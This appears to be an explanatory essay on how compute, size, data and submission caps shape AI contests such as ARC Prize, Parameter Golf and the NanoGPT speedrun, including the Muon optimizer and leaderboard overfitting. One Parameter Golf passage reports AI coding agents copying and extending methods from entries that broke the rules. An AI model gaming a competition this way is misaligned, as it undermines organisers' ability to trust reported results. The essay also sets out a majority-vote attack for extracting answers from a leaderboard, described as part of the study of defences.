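The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has just 7 million parameters. It works with the puzzle x, a current answer y, and a set of internal numbers z that serve as working memory. One small network updates z several times, using x, y and the existing z. It then updates y from y and the new z. The model repeats this cycle up to 16 times and can correct mistakes in the last answer each time. This is latent reasoning because z never becomes text, so an observer could read the successive draft answers but not the steps between them.

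The tiny model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Its paper won the top paper award in 2025, which is decided by judges and was worth $50,000, twice the prize for the highest score. The leaderboard gave little reason to build such a small model, since NVARC's main model was more than 500 times larger and fitted within the limits. Still, ARC Prize notes that NVARC's winning ensemble included components based on the tiny model. Faisal reports that in 2026 a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That score would have won in 2025 but was far behind the 2026 leaders.

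A small model can still take a long time to run. CompressARC, which won third prize for papers in 2025, has only 76,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the Tiny Recursive Model's, but it trains from scratch on each puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, 240 puzzles would take 80 hours on one card or 20 hours on four, which would exceed the time limit unless several puzzles could share a processor.

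Frieder took the opposite approach, starting with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model far too large for the hardware. It is a "mixture of experts", meaning that each layer holds hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This saves computation, but all the experts still have to be in memory. Frieder gives the model's size as 176 billion parameters, while Nguyen and Trinh give 125 billion. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, it would need 250 to 352 gigabytes, but the four L4 processors have 96 in total.

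Frieder shrank the model by removing some of its experts (pruning) and storing each number in the remaining experts with three bits (quantization), which allows only eight different values before scaling. At three bits per parameter, 176 billion parameters would need about 66 gigabytes. Such coarse rounding damages a model, so Frieder trained the compressed version to imitate the original. A small helper model also predicts the next few tokens for the large one to check, which speeds up text generation.

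On ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the agent work on a puzzle in separate workspaces. Each writes a program to transform the grids and tests it on the solved pairs, and then another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. In the games of ARC-AGI-3, the agent tries a short series of moves to test a guess about the rules. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which it can still consult when the earlier conversation no longer fits in the model's input. The agent keeps these files because they help it play, and they are also a readable record of its conclusions, though they don't show whether its next move follows from those conclusions. This system scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard.

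Tufa Labs' agent, The Duck, also plays by writing code. ARC Prize described the agent in mid-2026, when it won a prize for the best ARC-AGI-3 entry at the halfway stage. The program represents the game state as Python variables. An open-weight model with 27 billion parameters then reasons about the position, runs code, takes an action, observes the result and repeats. The model can receive the board as an image or a grid of characters, and can zoom in on one region. When the conversation grows too long, the program deletes the oldest messages but keeps the instructions.

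The team found that hand-built tools made the model play worse. It attributed its gains to the model's ability to use images and to better base models. The next two entries at that stage ran another open-weight model, which took images of the board as input and chose moves directly, without writing code. One of them had optional features for comparing possible moves, but its best run had them all switched off. Tufa Labs won the track in December with 72.56%.

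AlexNot is Case and Danger's readable system without a neural network. It looks for short programs because good explanations tend to be short. "Move every red shape to the bottom" describes many changed cells in a few words, whereas a list of the cells would be much longer and would not apply to a new grid. AlexNot scores candidate programs on their errors and length, then alters the better ones and tries again, as in evolution. It uses built-in detectors for simple patterns to decide which changes to try first. This produces a range of plausible programs instead of one.

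AlexNot scored 13.33% at a cost of $0.000035 a puzzle, while NVARC cost more than 5,000 times as much. On the contest's computers, AlexNot gets through all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes, less than 1% of the time allowed. Since that left more than 11 hours, Case and Danger added NVARC's neural system, and the two systems together scored 31.53% on the leaderboard.

Most of that score probably came from the neural half. Nguyen and Trinh found that the released version of NVARC's model averaged 28.96% alone, and that repeated runs of the same system typically differed by about two points. If Case and Danger used a similar version, AlexNot added about 2.6 points, some of which could be luck. The cap of 12 hours on four processors was enough to run both, but a far lower cap might have made the readable system the winner.

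### How much the cap explains

The hardware limit and the test stayed the same between 2025 and 2026, so neither can explain the rise in the winning score. Better models and better ways of using them must account for it. The most useful evidence on how much each contributed comes from Nguyen and Trinh, who made 189 runs with three open-weight models under the 2026 limits. All the scores below are on the same 120 semi-private puzzles:

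| System | Score |
|---|---|
| NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model, as released | 28.96% |
| The same model after more training and better scheduling | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after tuning | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, pruned | 56.67% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in Frieder's system | 87.22% |

Another year's work on the old design gained about four points. Replacing the model and fitting the new one into the limits gained up to 24 more. Frieder used the same newer model on the same hardware and scored 31 points higher still. The choice of model therefore mattered a great deal, but less than the engineering and additional training around it. This division is approximate, because most of the scores come from single runs and a technique that helps one model may do nothing for another. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

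Nguyen and Trinh's work with Qwen3.8-27B comes closest to measuring the effect of the cap itself. The original model scored 42.36% when the ARC Prize Foundation tested it with no time limit. Under the contest's limits, Nguyen and Trinh started at 26.81%, almost 16 points lower. They eventually recovered the whole loss and reached 44.03%, mostly by changing how the model spent its time. The comparison isn't perfect, since they had also trained their version on 1,036 of its own correct solutions.

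They calculated that the four processors could produce about 490 tokens a second with this model, or 21 million in the 12 hours allowed. That is about 62,000 tokens for each of the roughly 340 test grids (some puzzles have more than one). The model often writes tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, so there was time for only one long attempt per grid.

Nguyen and Trinh therefore started the long first attempt on every grid before allowing any second attempts. They limited the model's thinking to a fixed length, although its answers were rarely right when it reached the limit. After each answer, the model wrote a short Python program, and the system ran it on the solved pairs. A program that passed this check supplied a second answer that was usually correct, though a program can reproduce every example and still fail on the new grid.

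In theory, a run-time cap should discourage long chains of thought, but this one did so only partly. It limited how many long attempts entrants could make, but still left time for tens of thousands of words of reasoning on each grid. With a slower model or a shorter time limit, entrants might have had to give up long reasoning altogether.

Memory was the tighter limit for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A language model needs more memory as a conversation grows, so a model that takes up most of the processors' memory leaves little room for working on several puzzles at once. Nguyen and Trinh cut the experts in each layer from 512 to 384 and then to 296. Together with a more compact storage format, this raised the text the system could hold from 0.55 million tokens to 1.96 million. They chose which experts to keep partly by which ones the model used on ARC puzzles. Selecting by frequency of use alone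 lowered accuracy.

The cap clearly caused this kind of compression, because entrants could not have run the model uncompressed. It also led entrants to divide their running time explicitly. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes an entry that gives its language model at most 60% of the 12 hours, so that slow conversations can't use up the time set aside for an evolutionary search through programs.

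The largest input the rules don't limit is the training of the open-weight models. Companies trained these models on their own hardware for their own customers, and entrants benefited by downloading the weights. An entry that runs on four modest processors may therefore depend on far more computation than anyone in the contest paid for. As companies release better models, such a cap has less influence on what entrants build, because more of each system comes from outside the contest.

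### Results without the cap

In 2024 the organisers kept a second leaderboard that allowed commercial models and about 1,000 times as much compute. Its best entry scored 53.6%, almost the same as the ARChitects' 53.5% in the capped contest. Ryan Greenblatt's entry, which scored 43%, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write many Python programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the examples. The two leaderboards used different test puzzles, and ARC Prize suspected that the sets were not equally difficult. The second leaderboard also offered no prize money, so the top scores may be close partly because people tried harder in the capped contest.

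A year later the uncapped systems were well ahead on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost 14 points more than NVARC and cost 11 times as much per puzzle. The company Poetiq ran Gemini 3 Pro inside software that repeatedly revised its answers, which raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. The commercial systems were again tested on the semi-private puzzles and NVARC on the private ones, but Poetiq's 30-point lead over NVARC is too large to attribute to that difference.

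At the time, ARC Prize thought that reaching 85% accuracy was mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so cheaply still needed new scientific ideas. Within a year, four teams had reached 85% under the cap. Frieder's paper describes a great deal of engineering and no single new idea, which suggests that the organisers had separated the two problems too sharply.

ARC-AGI-3 allows a comparison within a single year. Commercial models did very badly at first, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score had risen to 7.78% by July. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in a test that cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December Claude Fable 5.2 led under the organisers' standard test conditions with 81.2%,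 and GPT-6.2 Astra had 70.3%. Tufa Labs' score of 72.56%, achieved in nine hours on one graphics processor, falls between the two.

Much of the variation comes from the software around a model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, about 30 points above its standard result, with an adapter that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect in an earlier model, whose score tripled when one setting retained its past reasoning and another condensed old material. Contest entrants design such software specifically for the contest's games, while the standard conditions are the same for every provider. Comparing Tufa Labs with the standard commercial results therefore understates what the commercial models can do.

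Uncapped teams also built agents that write programs. Zeng and colleagues' system makes a commercial model express each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. The system scored 99% on the public games, which developers can study in advance. In a paper that won first place in the 2026 paper track, Alexis Fox and co-authors give a model a complete history of what it saw and did and let it search that history with code. Similar designs succeed with and without the limits, so the cap is probably not why the best contest entries write readable programs. The cap better explains why entrants compressed a model to three bits per number to run it.

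### A card game with a time limit on every move

*Legends of Code and Magic* is a card game that researchers designed for contests between programs. Players build a deck from 120 randomly generated cards and cannot see each other's hands. The 2022 contest allowed a program 200 milliseconds for each move after the first and 256 megabytes of memory, but put no limit on training. The champion, ByteRL, had trained on an industrial scale. During play it ran its network on the current position and the moves so far, without searching through possible moves and their consequences.

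This looks like a direct result of the cap, since ByteRL's developers relied heavily on the input that the rules did not cap and needed only about 37 megabytes during play. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) tested whether search could have worked within the same time limit by training a network to imitate the runner-up and then adding search. The program generates several plans for its whole turn and many possible hands for the opponent. It simulates one reply for each, estimates who is then ahead, and chooses the plan with the best average.

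With search, the program beat ByteRL in 51.35% of 10,000 games under the official clock, compared with 26.8% for the same network without search. Search was therefore still useful within the time limit, at least on Rubin's hardware, which included a graphics processor that the original contest may not have allowed. The memory cap was a greater obstacle. Rubin's program needed about 900 megabytes with search and 535 without, largely because of the software library that runs the network, so it could not have entered the contest. Rubin thinks better engineering might reduce the memory use.

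Other changes in the game also favoured learning over search. Search programs had won when the game used a fixed set of cards, and trained networks began winning when every game had new cards. Rubin also wrote a simulator that plays 443 times as many games a second as the standard one, so search took less computing time than it had for the 2022 entrants. The champion's design probably reflects all of these conditions as well as the cap.

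The comparison also revealed a weakness that the contest had not tested. Rubin repeated an earlier experiment in which an opponent is trained to beat ByteRL, and the opponent won about 90% of games. Opponents trained the same way won 62% and 69% of games against two versions of the program with search. The version that held its opponent to 62% was only about even with ByteRL in direct play, so a ranking by wins would have placed the two about level.

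## Limits on training compute, model size and data

A run-time cap like the ARC Prize's does not limit training, and most strong entries start from models that companies trained at far greater expense. Other contests limit how a system is built. Entrants in these usually train a language model from scratch, so a record result depends more on the method and less on the starting model.

| Contest | What the rules fix | What entrants try to do | Main uncapped resource |
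|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | 16 megabytes for weights and code; ten minutes of training on eight H100 chips | Predict text as well as possible | Trial runs |
| NanoGPT speedrun | The text, the hardware and a target level of accuracy | Reach the target fastest | Model size and trial runs |
| BabyLM | 10 or 100 million words of text, read ten times at most | Score highest on language tests | Computation per word |
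| Hutter Prize | One processor core, 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours | Compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia into the smallest file | Work done before submission |

### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's Parameter Golf competition ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Entrants had to train on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and publish their code. At one byte per weight, the 16-megabyte limit allowed at most 16 million weights, about an eighth as many as in the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

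The score was bits per byte, which measures how far a model's predictions could compress a text. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits for that token, so

bits per byte = (sum of −log₂ p over all tokens) / (length of the text in bytes).

If the next token is four bytes long and the model gave it a probability of 1/16, the loss is 4 bits, or 1 bit per byte. At a probability of 1/4, the loss would be 2 bits, or 0.5 bits per byte. Lower is better, and dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models whose tokens differ in length.

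OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244, and the best verified entry before the deadline scored 1.058, which is 13.6% lower. Those scores mean that a megabyte of text would compress to 153 kilobytes with the starting model and 132 kilobytes with the best entry. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analysed all 2,037 pull requests, the proposed code changes that people submitted as entries, and found that a single technique rarely improved the score by more than 1%.

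Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came in the first six days, partly because the starting model was deliberately naive. It read text in separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so it had to predict the first tokens of each block with almost no context. Entrants moved the block forward 64 tokens at a time and scored only the new ones, which gave each scored token about 960 tokens of context. This lowered the score by 0.032 without changing the model. Scoring took 16 times as much computation, but scoring time did not count toward the ten-minute training limit.

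Because of the size limit, almost every entry used quantization. The starting model used eight bits per weight. Cutting this to six freed about four megabytes, enough to add two layers and make the layers wider. Entrants also simulated the rounding during training so that the weights would adapt to it. Entries that went much further, limiting each weight to two or three possible values, scored worse than average.

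Under contest theory, a size cap should encourage entrants to run the same layers several times, and a time limit should discourage it. According to OpenAI, the first accepted record to make repeated layers work was a compromise that repeated only two layers and began doing so midway through training. Paudel and Sheshappanavar counted 405 entries with some layer repetition. Entries that ran a single shared layer throughout, a more extreme form of the layer reuse in the Tiny Recursive Model, scored worse than average.

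The limits also favoured learning during the test. The rules let a model train on test text once it had predicted that text. One early entry predicted a passage, updated its weights on it, moved on to the next, and reset the weights at the end of each document. What a model learns this way does not count toward the 16-megabyte limit, and neither does a running count of the short sequences that have appeared so far. Such counts, known as n-gram statistics, are much older than neural language models, and several late entries mixed them into the network's predictions.

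To estimate what each technique contributed, Paudel and Sheshappanavar searched the entries' descriptions for 84 techniques and compared average scores with and without each one. This method overstates the value of techniques that became standard, because the entries without them are mostly early and weak. For example, six-bit weights appear to improve the score by 0.130, over three-quarters of the whole contest's improvement. Among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, almost every gain shrank to around zero. This does not show that the common techniques are useless, because most strong entries used them and the few that did not were probably unusual in other ways.

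One form of n-gram mixing kept an advantage of 0.080 among strong entries, which Paudel and Sheshappanavar take as evidence that it helps. But every entry in the comparison scored below 1.10, so an average lead of 0.080 puts the n-gram entries below 1.02 on average, well ahead of the best verified score of 1.058. The estimate must therefore depend heavily on self-reported scores. Verified records improved by only about 0.006 in the final week, when n-gram mixing and new forms of test-time training spread.

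Most entrants used AI coding agents, which made it easy to copy a leading entry and change one detail. This quickly spread both good ideas and invalid ones. OpenAI describes agents copying and further developing methods from entries that scored unusually well but broke the rules. On some days hundreds of entries arrived, too many for people to inspect, so the organisers built an agent to flag suspicious ones for human review. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 entries with scores below 0.9 because they suspected that test data had leaked into the models.

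### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the *Modded-NanoGPT* speedrun (Jordan, 2024), entrants compete to train a model on FineWeb with eight H100s to a loss of at most 3.28 in the least time. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the right token, so 3.28 is equivalent to a p of about 3.8% on every token. Because results vary from run to run, entrants must repeat theirs often enough to show that luck is an unlikely explanation.

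The first modded nanoGPT record, set in May 2024, was 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a time of 81.2 seconds (1.35 minutes).

Parameter Golf used the same text source and hardware as the speedrun, so comparing the two comes close to testing what a size cap does. The entrants' methods differed as one would expect from the caps. Speedrun entrants added tables of weights that the network looks up for each token, because a lookup takes little time and the speedrun doesn't limit storage. They also used low-precision numbers to speed up arithmetic, while Parameter Golf entrants used them mainly to save space. Parameter Golf entrants also ran some layers twice, which takes more time but adds no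 weights.

Much of the speedrun's progress came from existing techniques. METR classified every record, with help from an AI model, and attributed a 6.7-fold speedup to techniques that entrants imported directly, a 3.0-fold speedup to adapted ones and a 1.6-fold speedup to inventions. These multiply to the 31-fold total, allowing for rounding. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an invention, but a third of the later ones did, which suggests that entrants used up the known techniques before they needed new ones.

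Such a short race also penalises methods that start slowly. djdumpling and two classmates tried several newer optimizers, the procedures that decide how to change the weights at each training step. These optimizers keep long-running averages that need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, and the whole run lasted about 1,440. Training on shorter passages first made individual steps faster, but the software had to recompile its code several times, which took more time than the faster steps saved. Neither problem would matter much in a training run of several weeks. The team did succeed with a small correction to the attention layers that it had seen on the Parameter Golf leaderboard. The correction saved 30 steps and about 0.6 seconds.

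The rules don't limit how many experiments go into a record. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which coding agents worked on a track that counts training steps instead of seconds and lets entrants change little besides the optimizer. The agents made about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, and lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. An average run took 1.4 chip-hours, so the search used about 10,000 times as much compute as a run of the kind it was meant to shorten.

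The agents were good at combining and tuning published methods, but they could not improve on the baseline when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new. Newer models get further. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists 153 runs with 18 models, and the best result is 2,726 steps, by Claude Fable 5. If agents can use computation to set records this reliably, a training cap does less to protect entrants who cannot afford that computation.

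### Contests with little data or little memory

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that many of the most successful entries in BabyLM's first round made many passes over the text. The standard tracks now allow only ten passes, but compute is still uncapped, so an entrant can use more of it on each word, for example with a larger network or repeated layers.

The word limit also favoured training tasks that extract more from each sentence. An ordinary language model predicts each word from the words before it. A masked model fills in hidden words from the text on both sides, and it can return to the same sentence with different words hidden. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that a masked model won the 10-million-word track in the 2025 ranking on language tasks. This model adjusted which words it hid as training went on. Other strong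 entries combined both kinds of prediction. But a word limit does not guarantee progress in every area. After the second round, which added a track with images, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) still reported much room for improvement, especially in models that learn from images and text together.

The NanoGPT Slowrun is unusual among contests in varying the compute limit between tracks while keeping the training text the same. One track allows two hours on eight H100s, and another has almost no limit on hardware or time. Q Labs, which runs the contest, reports that entrants' approaches differ significantly with the compute budget, though this is its own description and not a controlled comparison.

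The Hutter Prize, founded by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter in 2006, measures compression directly. Since 2020, entrants have had to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia so that a program can restore it exactly, and the program's own size counts toward the total. The rules ban graphics processors. A large trained network would add more to the total than it saved, so the winning programs start with little built-in information and learn from the text as they process it. They combine many simple statistical predictors and adjust the weight given to each after every bit. The 2024 winners, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll, reached about 110.8 million bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte. This figure is not comparable with the Parameter Golf scores, because Wikipedia files contain a lot of repetitive markup and the program can learn from the whole gigabyte.

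Both size-capped contests thus rewarded learning from text the model had already predicted. One used a neural network on eight powerful chips, and the other used statistics on a single processor core. Hutter Prize entrants can also do unlimited work in advance. One earlier winner searched for an order of the Wikipedia articles that put similar ones together, which made the text easier to predict.

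### Muon, from the speedrun to large models

The best-known invention from these contests is Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and collaborators introduced to the speedrun in October 2024. It cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The usual optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of each weight's update separately, based on that weight's recent history, whereas Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once.

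A proposed change to a matrix can be split into independent directions, each with its own strength, and a few directions usually dominate. Muon makes the strengths nearly equal, so that the network also learns from the weaker directions. Finding each direction exactly would be too slow. Jordan instead rescales the matrix and applies a formula five times that changes every strength s to

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

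Strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.68 and 0.71. A graphics processor can make this change to all directions at once with ordinary matrix multiplication, without computing the directions themselves.

Muon came only partly from the speedrun. Jordan had worked out many of the details in an earlier speed contest on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had proposed this way of equalising the strengths in a theoretical paper. The language-model speedrun provided a quick public test, and because it was timed, Jordan had a reason to find a fast approximation.

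Jordan accepts that some speedrun methods probably won't work at larger scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. As evidence that others do, Jordan enlarged an October 2024 version of the recipe to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense test for $233, against $576 for an earlier reproduction. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reports beating the original GPT-2 for about $73, with many improvements taken from the speedrun. These models are small by current standards.

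Muon went much further. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Liu and colleagues prepared it for larger models by adding weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, and adjusting the size of the updates. They then trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the later models that used Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses Muon for most of the model because it learns faster and more stably, but keeps AdamW for several parts, including the layers that read in tokens and predict the next one.

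Several companies' adoption of Muon shows that it works on large models, but not how much it helps there. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers after careful tuning and found that the speedup from Muon and similar methods over AdamW fell from 1.4-fold at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. But *Muon* (2025), a study of the optimizer in newer model designs, found that it needed about half as much computation as AdamW and that its advantage grew slightly with model size. Tuning may explain part of the disagreement, since Wen and colleagues found that the claimed speedups shrank when the baselines were well tuned.

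The result also depends on which resource the comparison holds fixed. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons with equal data. With equal time, it led on image models but AdamW led on language models, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. Jordan had measured an overhead below 2% in the speedrun, where entrants had spread Muon's extra work across the eight chips. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that Muon also made more progress per step in image-generating models of up to 15 billion parameters, but its slower steps cancelled some or all of that lead. A competition that caps data could therefore favour a different optimizer from one that caps time, and under a time cap the quality of the code could decide the winner.

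A short race may also favour Muon because, according to *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026), it is typically fast only early in training. Its steps stay about the same size even near a good solution, so it tends to overshoot. The paper's experiments suggest starting with Muon and switching to AdamW later.

A ranking that is correct on the contest's score may not hold once models are put to use. Developers usually fine-tune a model, training it further on a narrower task, and this can make it lose some earlier knowledge. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 to 600 million parameters in nearly 600 runs and fine-tuned them in about 29,000 more. When they tuned the optimizers Muon and AdamW to each reach the lowest loss before fine-tuning, Muon always did better. After fine-tuning,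 AdamW gave the better combination of new learning and retained knowledge if the original training had used enough text.

On a set of mathematics questions, that point came at 320 tokens per parameter (about 9.6 billion tokens in total) for the smallest models and at 10 tokens per parameter (about 6 billion in total) for the largest. In a contest scored on loss before fine-tuning, Muon would have won in every case. It is unknown whether the reversal continues in models a thousand times larger, and the companies that use Muon have presumably seen no reason to abandon it.

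### Gains that appear only at scale

Results across many techniques are less encouraging for small contests than the result for Muon. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from small models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced computation by less than a factor of ten, and most individually reduced it by less than a factor of two.

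Much of the missing progress came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The first was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM network. In experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The trend implies about 77 times less at the scale of leading models in 2017. In a small-scale contest at that time, the transformer would probably have won, but by a margin that greatly understated its importance.

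A contest with a small compute cap might have missed the change in how to divide a growing compute budget between a bigger model and more text. An influential rule from 2020 put most of the increase into bigger models, and a 2022 correction increased model size and text equally. The two rules give similar results at small scale and diverge only as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency. The transformer contributes a factor of 352 and the corrected rule a factor of 3.7. Together they give a factor of about 1,300, which leaves less than a factor of three for everything else. These figures are extrapolations, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters.

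The smaller improvements saved about the same proportion of computation at every scale that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so a modest gain from a contest on small models can carry over to larger ones. This pattern also means that organisers who cap compute tightly will mostly find improvements of this kind, and will have trouble recognising a method whose benefits appear only at larger scales.

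### How much innovation fits under a cap

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how many innovations in large models researchers could have developed with limited computation or hardware. Barnett was interested in caps as regulation, but the same calculation applies to contests. The study lists 36 innovations used in training two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computation used for the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more hardware than eight H100s, the machine used in the speedrun and Parameter Golf.

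A cap on the number of chips and a cap on total computation exclude different work. A technique for dividing a model among hundreds of chips may need only a few test steps, and so little total computation, but nobody can test it without the chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible amount of computation, while one method for predicting several tokens at once took almost 10,000 times as much as the original transformer paper. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year, so a fixed cap on computation would exclude more of them over time.

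Barnett counts only the experiments in published papers on successful ideas. Researchers also spend compute on failed ideas, and Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs show how much this can add. Including it would push some innovations over the caps. Barnett's method also has an opposite bias, because it assumes that researchers under a cap would run the same experiments as before, when they might use smaller models, stop unpromising runs sooner, or choose different problems. Barnett considers it plausible that strict caps would shift research toward innovations that take little compute to develop and are most useful in small systems, as the theory of directed technical change would suggest. Parameter Golf is an example of such a shift, as entrants worked on six-bit weights and better file compression.

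Barnett also leaves out the later work of confirming that an idea holds up at scale. Jordan could invent Muon within the caps that Barnett considers, but Liu and colleagues needed far more computation to show that it worked in a large model, Moonlight. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a speedrun record from early 2025 took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training Moonlight, which uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, took about 10²³, nearly 200,000 times as many. Eight H100s would need about five months to do that, even at their full theoretical speed.

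## Submission limits and private test sets

Caps on computing, model size and data restrict what entrants can build. Submission caps and private test sets are meant to prevent adaptive overfitting. This happens when entrants use repeated feedback on their scores to tune their work to a test set, so the scores overstate real ability.

### How scores give the test away

Suppose a contest asks 4,000 yes-or-no questions and shows each entrant's exact accuracy. An entrant who changes one answer and resubmits learns the correct answer to that question, because the score goes either up or down. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe another attack, which needs only rough scores and no knowledge of the subject:

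1. Submit many sets of random answers. Each scores about 50%, but some do slightly better by luck.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. Answer each question the way most of the kept sets answer it.

Each kept set of answers is right on only about 50.6% of the questions that count toward the public score, but a majority vote across hundreds of sets combines these small advantages. After 1,000 submissions, the combined answers should score about 61% on those questions, though they would still be right only half the time on the rest. The attack works even if the organiser rounds scores to the nearest percentage point, and Kaggle was rounding to five decimal places.

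The danger comes from choosing submissions in the light of earlier scores. If entrants fixed all k submissions in advance, the probability that any score on n questions would be wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

The likely error then grows very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of k. When each submission can depend on earlier scores, that guarantee no longer holds, and the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). For 4,000 questions, the difference looks like this:

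| Submissions | Largest likely error if fixed in advance (95% confidence) | Inflation from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.6 points | 11 points |
| 10,000 | 4.0 points | 31 points |

Honest entrants can also get inflated scores by trying many versions and keeping the best. If a system solves 24% of puzzles in the long run, about the rate of the ARC Prize winner in 2025, its score on a test of 120 puzzles has a standard error of √(0.24 × 0.76 / 120), or 3.9 percentage points. If an entrant submits 100 equally good systems whose successes are independent, the best will score about 34% on average, 10 points above its long-run rate.

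Real entries are rarely independent. Versions of one system tend to solve the same puzzles, so an easy set of puzzles raises all their scores together. Only the part of luck that differs between entries can make one stand out. If the correlation between scores is r, the inflation in the best score is √(1 − r) times what it would be if the entries were independent.

| Equally good entries | 120 puzzles, independent | 120 puzzles, correlation 0.9 | 10,000 puzzles, independent |
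|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 points | 1.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 3.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 12.6 points | 4.0 points | 1.4 points |

A private test set removes this inflation, because an entry that was lucky on the public problems is no more likely than any other to be lucky on the private ones. Luck can still affect the final ranking. The 2025 ARC Prize winner beat the runner-up by 7.5 points on 120 private puzzles. If the two systems' successes were independent, the standard error of that difference would be 5.2 points, so the lead would be suggestive but not conclusive. If both systems tended to solve the same puzzles, the standard error would be smaller and the lead would be stronger evidence.

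Organisers who can generate new problems automatically can reduce the role of luck as much as they like by using more of them. The White-Box Estimation Challenge's organisers promised to use enough new networks in the final run to separate close competitors, according to a reply in the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*. ARC Prize has less freedom to do this because people write its puzzles by hand and test them on other people.

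### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, updates an entrant's score on the public leaderboard only if a new entry beats their previous best by a set margin. It also rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of that margin. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the leaderboard shows an error rate of 24%. An entry with an error rate of 23.5% leaves the display at 24%, while an entry with 22.6% changes it to 23%.

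With a one-point margin, the displayed error can fall only about 100 times, however many entries someone submits. Most submissions therefore reveal almost nothing. A larger margin leaks less but hides more real progress, and the best compromise depends on the size of the test set. With a suitable margin, the error in the displayed best score is at most proportional to

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

This error bound grows so slowly with the number of submissions, k, that organisers could in principle allow unlimited submissions. The drawback is that entrants don't learn how their weaker entries did. Blum and Hardt accept this because a leaderboard needs only each team's best score, and because accurately scoring a very long series of adaptive submissions appears computationally infeasible.

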